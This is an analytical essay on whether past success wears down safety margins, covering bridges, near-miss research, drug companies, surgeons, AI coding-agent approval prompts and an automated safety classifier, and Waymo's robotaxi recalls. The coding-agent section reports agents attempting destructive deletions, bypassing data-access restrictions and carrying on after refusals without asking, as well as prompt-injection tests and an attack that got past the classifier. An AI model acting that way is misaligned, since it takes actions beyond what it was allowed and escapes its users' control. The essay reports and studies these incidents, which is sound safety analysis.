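Suppose that 10 of 1,000 bridges collapse, and that designers had cut the safety margin on 8 of those 10. To tell whether the cuts made collapse more likely, researchers also need to know how many of the 990 bridges that stood had reduced margins.

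| Standing bridges with a cut margin | Collapse rate with a cut | Collapse rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of 990 | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| 792 of 990 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the first row, bridges whose safety margins were cut collapse about 15 times as often as the others. In the second row, the cuts make no difference. The ten collapses are the same in both rows, so we can't tell which row is right by studying only the collapses, however closely we look.

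A few researchers have avoided this problem by following whole industries or running experiments, so they recorded successes as well as failures. They tested parts of the chain Petroski describes, in which success makes people confident, so they cut the safety margin, and the thinner margin leads to a failure.

### Sticking with what worked

In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied 25 American airlines and 125 trucking companies for five years before and five years after deregulation, which changed how both industries competed. They measured success by profit as a share of sales, compared with the industry's median. They measured persistence by how little a company's strategy varied after deregulation, using figures such as marketing costs per mile.

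Companies that had been more profitable changed less. Among airlines, past profits one standard deviation higher went with 0.83 standard deviations more persistence, compared with only 0.24 among trucking companies. Profits then fell further at the more persistent companies, although this link was weak in trucking.

The fall in profits may have had little to do with persistence. Unusually profitable companies tend to drop back toward the average whatever they do, and the companies that persisted had been unusually profitable. In a rough check using the published correlations, holding past profits constant shrinks the correlation between persistence and the change in profits from −0.12 to about −0.01 in trucking and from −0.39 to about −0.21 among airlines. With only 25 airlines, chance could easily produce a correlation of −0.21.

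Audia and his colleagues also ran an experiment, which is better evidence of what success does to people. They had 168 business students each run a simulated cellphone company for 13 rounds, and gave a randomly chosen group detailed tips that made them more successful. After the eighth round the market changed, and spending more and more on advertising and sales staff stopped working. The students who had been more successful were more likely to keep doing it. They were also more satisfied and more confident in their strategy, and they bought less information from executives who had criticized their company's decisions. One weakness is that the tips gave these students a strategy as well as success, so they may have been trusting the advice rather than their own record.

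Neither study was about safety, and persistence can protect a safety margin as well as erode it, as when a successful company keeps its inspection schedule unchanged. The game is closer to Petroski's argument because persisting in it meant extending a trend, as bridge designers did when they kept lengthening their spans.

### Near misses that feel like successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss made riskier choices than people who did not. The same probability of failure felt less dangerous to them, though they didn't necessarily think failure had become less probable.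 If so, teaching managers more statistics might not help much.

A near miss should often make people more cautious. Suppose a new design is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one fails 1% of the time and has a near miss 2% of the time, while a bad one fails 10% of the time and has a near miss 20% of the time. Before any trial, the chance of failure is 5.5%. One trouble-free trial lowers it to 4.8%, but a near miss raises it to 9.2%, because near misses mostly happen to bad designs. Someone who counts the near miss as a success would estimate the risk at about half its real level.

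*Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports that Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey found the same tendency in 142 pilots. The participants read about other pilots who took off in doubtful weather without the training to fly on instruments. The stories began the same way but ended in either an uneventful flight, a lucky escape from cloud or a crash. Participants judged the pilots who escaped much like those who had no trouble, but thought those who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk. Most participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience, so airline crews might respond differently.

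These ratings show how people judge a decision. In 2011, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin used choices about floods and hurricanes to test whether people also give up protection after a near miss. Newswise reports that people who had experienced a near miss chose less flood insurance than others, and sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters made the same mistake as the general public.

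People facing real hurricanes show less of this effect. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 871 Florida residents as Hurricane Dorian approached in 2019, and 255 of them again several months after it had missed the state (*Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, 2024). Average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4. Estimates of how likely a flood was did not change significantly, which fits Dillon and Tinsley's view that near misses affect feelings more than calculations. But worry was one of four measures of perceived risk, and if nothing had changed, at least one of four independent measures would still show so clear a difference about 7% of the time. The first survey also took place during the emergency, so worry may simply have returned to its usual level.

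An earlier study found almost no false sense of security after Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 when some residents had already evacuated. That experience played only a minor part in whether people left for Hurricane Fran later that year. In *Close encounters*, Dillon attributes such differences to how people interpret a near miss. They tend to take more risk if they see it as a disaster they avoided, and more precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

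Managers may be able to influence which view people take. Design World describes a study of NASA's records of problems on uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. The study found that staff recognized more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. This is a correlation, and leaders may have stressed safety most on projects where near misses were easier to spot.

### Drug companies that learned and forgot

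*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) develops a theory from the Challenger and Columbia accidents and then tests it on the drug industry. The sample includes all 146 companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004, of which 48 had a serious error and 98 did not.

After a serious error, companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles about new clinical trials, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. Haunschild and her colleagues interpreted this as a shift from innovation to safety. Over time the shift faded, and more errors followed.

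Francisco Polidoro thinks success is part of the reason. In *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* (Becker's Hospital Review), he says that a company that prevents a repeat of its error gains a false sense of security. But he and his colleagues also mention staff turnover, reorganization, new executives and pressure from investors. Counts of patents and trials can't show which of these mattered most.

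It is also unclear whether the companies became less careful. A company that shifts its focus back to innovation may release more new drugs, and each one is another chance for an error even if the company tests it just as thoroughly. The definition of a serious error included cases where the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve a drug or required a new warning on its label. In those cases, an outside check may have worked as intended. Some of the extra testing after an error was probably a response to a specific problem, and the company could reasonably stop that testing once it had solved the problem.

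*A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* later simulated the cycle. In the simulation, how long a company takes to respond to an error affects how well it learns in later cycles. Because the simulation is built on the assumption that companies learn and forget this way, it can't confirm that they do.

### Does success make the next failure more likely?

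Researchers can also test directly whether a record of success predicts failure. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai did this in 2010 for organizations that launch rockets into orbit. They used each organization's running totals of successful and failed launches to predict whether its next launch would fail. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes and retained the lessons longer, according to the university press release *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010).

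This fits the idea that success teaches people little, but the method has a serious flaw. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) applied a standard version of the method to random data in which every attempt had the same 1% chance of failing. Past outcomes therefore had no effect on later ones, yet in one example each failure appeared to lower the chance of a later failure by 3.1 percentage points, and each success appeared to raise that chance slightly.

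The reason becomes clearer if the attempts are grouped by how many failures came before them:

1. Each group is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because that failure starts the next group. Only the last group may have no failure.
2. Within a group, the failure therefore always comes when the total of past successes is highest, so success seems to lead to failure.
3. The overall risk isn't rising, so the formula can fit the data only if each failure seems to bring the risk back down.

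The same flaw can make complacency appear where there is none, which matters even more for Petroski's thesis. An analyst could run the same analysis on a series of coin tosses and conclude that success leads to failure. The usual significance tests don't detect the error, because running totals violate their assumptions. Bennett and Snyder don't claim that this overturns Madsen and Desai's result, since additional controls may have reduced the problem.

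Bennett and Snyder then looked at American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. The standard method seemed to show that hospitals learned from deaths, but it showed an effect twice as large when the researchers assigned the deaths at random. They then applied a method without the flaw to about 111,600 transplants. If a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same hospital was roughly two-thirds more likely to die that soon. Earlier deaths made no clear difference. The hospitals showed little sign of learning from failure, although a lasting problem at a hospital could hide some learning by causing several deaths in a row.

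The best evidence that success can improve performance comes from surgeons. *Learning from My Successes and from Others' Failures* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) covers 6,516 heart bypass operations performed by 71 Massachusetts surgeons over ten years. The surgeons were learning a new technique for operating without stopping the heart. The analysis adjusted for patients' health and for lasting differences between surgeons and hospitals.

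| Each earlier outcome | Change in the odds that a later patient dies |
|---|---|
| Surgeon's own success | 0.7% lower |
| Surgeon's own failure (a patient's death) | 19% higher |
| Failure by a colleague at the same hospital | 3.5% lower |

A colleague's successes made no clear difference, and the evidence that a colleague's failures did is only borderline. KC et al. suggest that people credit their own successes to skill and effort but blame their failures on bad luck, so they look for lessons mainly in other people's failures. But surgeons seemed to learn more from their own failures once they had had more successes.

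This study also used running totals, so its significance tests may be unreliable. But the flaw that Bennett and Snyder found would make success look harmful and failure look helpful, and the surgeons' own records show the opposite. A more likely problem is that some surgeons took on sicker patients over time and the data did not capture the change. More of their patients would then have died as time went on, even if the surgeons had not learned the wrong lesson from earlier deaths.

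Independent data would also be useful because one of the authors, Francesca Gino, was later accused of academic fraud over other research. Seadle discusses the accusation in *The Many Co-Authors Project*. The website Many Co-Authors now collects information on where the data came from for every article Gino wrote with others.

Failure plays a larger role in newer research on surgeons. A 2024 study by Sunkee Lee and a colleague covered more than 300 California surgeons who performed bypass operations between 2003 and 2018. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the surgeons' performance improved as their failures accumulated, up to a point, and then declined. *Driven to Distraction* describes the evidence on organizational learning from failure as inconclusive and even conflicting.

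### Which links have support

The link from success to confidence has the best support. In the cellphone game, Audia and his colleagues created the difference in success themselves, so initial differences in management skill can't explain why the more successful students were more confident. The near-miss experiments also show that people give too much credit to decisions that turned out well by luck.

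Some evidence supports the next link, from confidence to thinner margins. People in experiments gave up insurance and were less willing to evacuate, and drug companies shifted attention away from safety. But the experiments mostly used imagined situations, and they tested near misses rather than long runs of trouble-free success. An engineer whose last twenty bridges have shown no problems is in a different position from a homeowner whom a hurricane has just missed.

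Simple mechanics explains why a beam or cable with a thinner margin is more likely to fail. The link between margins and failure is harder to establish for an organization, which may cut one safeguard while improving another. Only the drug company evidence here links a weaker focus on safety to later errors in the same organizations, and those companies may have had more errors partly because they developed more drugs.

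The surgeons' results are a good reason to doubt that success generally makes failure more likely. They repeated a similar operation many times and soon learned whether each patient had survived, so their successes could reflect growing skill. Bridge designers who keep lengthening their spans benefit less from such practice, because each new bridge is harder than the last.

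## Coding agents and the approval prompt

The evidence for how Theodore Cooper or NASA's managers came to trust a design is mostly letters and testimony. Users of AI coding agents leave a much fuller record, because the software can log every action they approve or refuse.

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools. To fix a bug, it reads files, edits code, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until the tests pass or it needs help. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the programming site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers said they used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller.

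Developers usually review the code an agent writes, but not everything the agent does along the way. A command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code. So Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for approval before every file edit and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls these settings "purposefully conservative."

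Users soon tired of the permission prompts. By March 2026 they were approving 93% of them, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) acknowledges that over time people stopped paying close attention. They could avoid many prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do little damage, but this took work to set up and maintain. They could also turn off all the prompts with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option.

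### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, according to a passage of the study in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next. Anthropic interprets the increase as a change of strategy, in which users start out checking each step before the agent takes it and, with experience, let the agent work and step in when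 something goes wrong.

Part of the rise in interruptions probably comes from the shift away from approving each action, because people who approve each action can refuse a bad one and have less need to interrupt. If both kinds of session have equally many turns, this shift could explain the whole rise only if people interrupted about 21% of turns in sessions without approvals and 1% in sessions with them. If the real gap is smaller, experienced users also interrupt more often within the same kind of session, which supports Anthropic's interpretation.

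However, people mostly interrupt to improve the work. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or corrections. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted something. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that only a tiny fraction of actions in Anthropic's study were irreversible, but approval beforehand matters most for those actions.

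In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more freedom approved actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. These are self-reports from a sample that was not representative. Still, experienced users seem to supervise the quality of the work differently and supervise dangerous actions less.

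### The planted command

By August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are probably for harmless commands that a careful reader would approve too, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic points out that users do push back on other requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

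To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested auto mode, its automated check, on the same commands.

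| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Human review would also have been a poor backup for auto mode, since people caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

The difference is large, but the test probably exaggerates it. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and may reasonably have assumed that nothing bad could happen in an artificial environment. Because the test included only dangerous commands, a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Judging the result therefore requires a count of false alarms, which Anthropic's article doesn't give. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome.

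People did much better in a separate experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what the user wanted. Those who had to approve each action refused about 60% of the excessive ones. But the day was short, and supervising the agent was their only task, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done. Human review may therefore work reasonably well when prompts are few and people have nothing else to do, but developers rarely use coding agents under those conditions.

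### Trust, habit or fatigue

Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like success wearing down a safeguard within a few hours. Each harmless prompt is a small success, and after fifty of them a tester can fairly conclude that the next is probably harmless too. Reading the next command then seems like a waste of time, even though the tester could still find out by reading it whether that particular command is dangerous.

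But tiredness or boredom would produce the same decline. The article also doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Testers let 83% of the dangerous commands through even early in a session, so most of the failure came before any decline. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work.

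*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. About a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and nearly as many said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. A larger share, 42%, sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring." Another, with three hours to deliver something, said he would not read anything at all.

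Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust. The cause affects what would help. If people trust agents too much, reports of failures might make them more careful, but if they are tired, they need fewer prompts.

Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions this way, but the gap remained after the analysis adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A belief that nothing ever goes wrong therefore doesn't explain the carelessness of developers who knew of a problem.

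People who review an agent's finished code also become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code that agents submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Their approval rate for human-written code fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

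Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than earned trust, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly as before. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The companies updated their agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the code improved, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more of it.

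Bad design also gives users a reason to stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had allowed all actions in advance, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action. A prompt typically shows the command, which may look routine, but not its effect on the user's files.

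### From human approval to automated review

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in Claude Code in March 2026. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

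Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on August 14. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026) reports that an update on September 25 extended the default to every plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. In late October the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would make the same change a week later on individual and team plans. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

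OpenAI has built a similar check for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "a safer default." The check applies when Codex requests permission to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that only the reviewer changes and the sandbox's limits stay the same. In June, however, Codex still sent these requests to a person unless the user chose otherwise, as *The End of Code Review?* (Vaughan, 2026) shows.

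Anthropic argues that auto mode strengthens protection because most users had already stopped reviewing carefully. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, so it restores a check that those users had removed.

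Data from real use seem to support Anthropic. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and anyone who followed Anthropic's advice would have kept the riskiest work under manual approval, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions.

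Safety was one motive for auto mode, but Anthropic would have had reason to want it even if the automated check had only matched human review. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says human oversight "becomes the bottleneck" when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, and business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

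### Rehberger's objection

Before Anthropic launched auto mode, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had applied Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to AI. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* quotes his central claim that "organizations confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security." Rehberger argues that language models don't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker tries to mislead them, but vendors let them take consequential actions anyway. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so vendors and users become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time."

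The pattern of success wearing down safety margins is a fairly good description of the users who turned off their prompts, though fatigue was probably at least as important. It is a weaker description of Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default, because the company first tested the mode against dangerous commands and deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in material it reads. It tried each of 72 scenarios ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

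Even so, the second result provides little evidence about the classifier. The latest Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks with no additional safeguards, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Even if real attacks resembled the 72 scenarios, the lack of any successes would be consistent with up to about 4% of real attacks working. Real attackers can also study the system and try again. On August 26, twelve days after the default changed, Rehberger's blog reported a successful attack on Claude Code in auto mode, according to Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?*.

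The programmer Simon Willison takes a position between the two. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he agrees that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. He had predicted "a challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026. He now prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which would limit the damage if either a human or an automated reviewer made a mistake.

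A better check can also encourage people to take more risk, as William Starbuck and Frances Milliken warned about machines that managers believe have become safer. In Anthropic's test, people let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, about an eighth as many. If users responded by giving agents so much more work that the agents attempted eight times as many dangerous actions, the benefit would disappear. If people really catch 60% of bad actions, as in the simulated day, less than a fourfold increase would cancel the benefit. Nobody has published how much the number of dangerous attempts has grown.

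### Whether Anthropic cut a margin

The first of the four questions, whether anyone cut a margin, has different answers for users and for Anthropic. Users who turned off the prompts clearly cut one. Anthropic replaced the prompts, which could have been a strong safeguard if people had read every one, with a safeguard that is probably stronger than the checking most people actually did. Careful users may be an exception. Anthropic changed the default only for people who hadn't chosen one, and offered some of the others the option to switch. So someone who read every prompt but had never changed the settings would have lost a good check unless they noticed and switched back, while someone who had turned the prompts off by default could keep them off.

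Past success was one of several reasons for users to rely less on human approval, but it was hardly a reason for Anthropic. The company based its argument on tests, not on the fact that nothing had gone wrong. AISC also relied on tests when it raised the permitted stress in steel beams, but its researchers could load real beams until they failed, while Anthropic had to use artificial attacks and testers with nothing at stake.

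Many of the warnings so far can also be read as reassurance. Anthropic describes three dangerous actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. This is evidence that the check works, but also that agents attempt dangerous actions during ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents that went further. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and it got around restrictions on access to data. The company found minimal real-world impact, but it briefed the White House because some of the websites belonged to government agencies.

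The good record of coding agents comes partly from conditions that are now changing. In the February study, half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a user was usually close by. But the longest turns had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. An agent that works for hours can make an early mistake and build on it before anyone looks. It can also respond to a refusal by finding another route. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from an agent. The agent then stopped asking but carried on with the task, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits. Tired people miss different commands on different days, but with automated review many users now depend on the same classifier, so an attack that gets past it once may work on many computers.

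## Robotaxis: Waymo's changes to how its cars drive

Robotaxis have a longer safety record than coding agents, and it is easier to measure because people notice a crash more reliably than a careless approval. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs thousands of driverless cars in American cities. It has removed safeguards as its record has grown, and in 2026 it had to put some back.

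### From Phoenix to the freeways

An automated car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work. The domain might include city streets on sunny days but not highways or blizzards. A narrow domain is a safety margin because it keeps the car out of conditions it may handle badly. A safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and can take over, is another safety margin.

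Waymo has given up both kinds of margin in steps. It began offering driverless rides in Phoenix in October 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta (Campus Safety, *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, 2026). In 2025 it expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). By November 2026 it operated in 13 areas and used freeways in five of them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

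Waymo usually argues that its cars are safe by comparing them with human drivers. In December 2025 it cited 100 million driverless miles and 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury. That is good evidence for continuing the same service but weaker evidence for the next step. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported that Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Waymo opened freeways to the public later that year, so those miles provide little evidence of how its cars would handle freeway roadworks.

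### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Fortune reported that November. It found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The reduction for serious crashes was 95%, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Such a comparison sets crashes per mile against an estimated rate for people driving in similar conditions. That rate is hard to estimate because crash rates differ between city streets and freeways, and people don't report every minor crash. But even if human drivers had only half as many injury crashes as Waymo assumed, its cars would still have 64% fewer.

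The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo did the analysis itself and counted only crashes, so a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't affect the result.

### "Confidently assertive" driving

Waymo's cars used to yield to almost anyone. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a change that people in San Francisco had noticed by late 2025. One driver saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel. Another Waymo started to accelerate when a pedestrian had barely cleared the front of the car, and police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn.

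Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive." He called this "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco." He also said cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. A Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get around it, as most people would.

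Some of the old caution may not have been a safety margin, because a car that waits too long can block an ambulance or tempt the drivers behind to swerve around it. Still, Ludwick's reasons concerned traffic and growth. He didn't argue that years of safe driving had shown the cars to be more careful than necessary. His explanation is therefore closer to Rasmussen's account, in which pressure for efficiency moves people toward the limit of safe operation, than to Petroski's.

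### How a harmless feature became dangerous

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses. Waymo explained why in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The software already had features to keep the cars from getting in the way of "priority vehicles," such as public buses and school buses, and these features had not caused the problem before. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

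| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August 20 release widely |
| September 22 | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph and then passes a bus |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| November 5–17 | All 3,067 affected cars receive the fix |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |

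Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behavior between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions. On their own, twelve passes without a collision are fairly weak evidence of safety, since they are consistent with a collision risk of up to about 22% per pass. The real risk was probably far lower, because the cars could still detect and brake for pedestrians.

The fault resembles Sibly and Walker's minor factors, which became critical as bridges grew. In both cases, an old part became dangerous because something around it had changed. An engineer at the Dee bridge could see that the girders were longer, but one who checked only Waymo's priority-vehicle features would have found nothing new, because the change was in another part of the software.

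There is no mention of the assertive driving style in the filing as a cause of the problem with the buses, or in any other context. Readers might suspect that the same decision led to both, because the buses became a problem at about the time people noticed the more aggressive driving.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about thirty years, doubts that the explanation in the filing is complete. He notes that in many of the videos the cars never visibly slowed down. He speculates that Waymo had made a bigger change, to an end-to-end machine learning system, but he has no direct evidence.

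### Violations after the fix

Waymo's software updates did not stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had announced the updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The NTSB is examining incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix may still have helped, because NHTSA had been collecting reports for about a year and the fault had existed for only two months before the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to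 St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That is encouraging, though many violations probably go unrecorded where buses have no cameras.

The school district had asked Waymo to stop driving in Austin while children were traveling to and from school. That November, a NHTSA official asked in an email whether the company had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request. It told a local television station that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers, and that the cars' behavior around buses had improved since the update.

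Koopman thinks a good average safety record doesn't excuse failing at something this simple. He compares Waymo to a driver who contests a ticket by pointing out that he has passed dozens of school buses and not hit a child yet. In his view, a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human in every situation, and Waymo should have kept its cars away from stopped school buses until it had solved the problem.

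Koopman also estimates that Waymo's roughly 200 cars in Austin had 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars, compared with about 1 for every 100 human drivers. But in late 2025 the fleet averaged about 650 miles per car each week, perhaps three times as much as a private car, which would reduce the gap from about twelvefold to fourfold per mile. Of the ticketed drivers, 98% did not get a second ticket that semester, which Koopman takes as a sign that people learn from tickets. But if only about 1% of drivers get a ticket at all, a repeat rate of 2% doesn't suggest that they learned anything.

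Waymo could argue that a citywide shutdown during school hours would put its passengers into cars with human drivers, who crash more often. That objection is reasonable, but it is much less convincing against Koopman's narrower suggestion of avoiding scheduled bus stops at the times when buses use them, because that would have affected far fewer trips.

### Closed lanes

Waymo's cars also had trouble with construction zones on freeways. In April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made improvements. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. As with the school buses, a rule meant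 to prevent one problem could cause another.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, recalled 3,871 cars and began to update their software on June 16. It started to return to freeways on June 25. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, points out that the last three came days after another software update.

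On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard." It cited three cars that it said had entered a construction closure near Burlingame on November 5 and one that had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic the next day. The department noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action over similar incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

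Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. California will lift its ban when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems.

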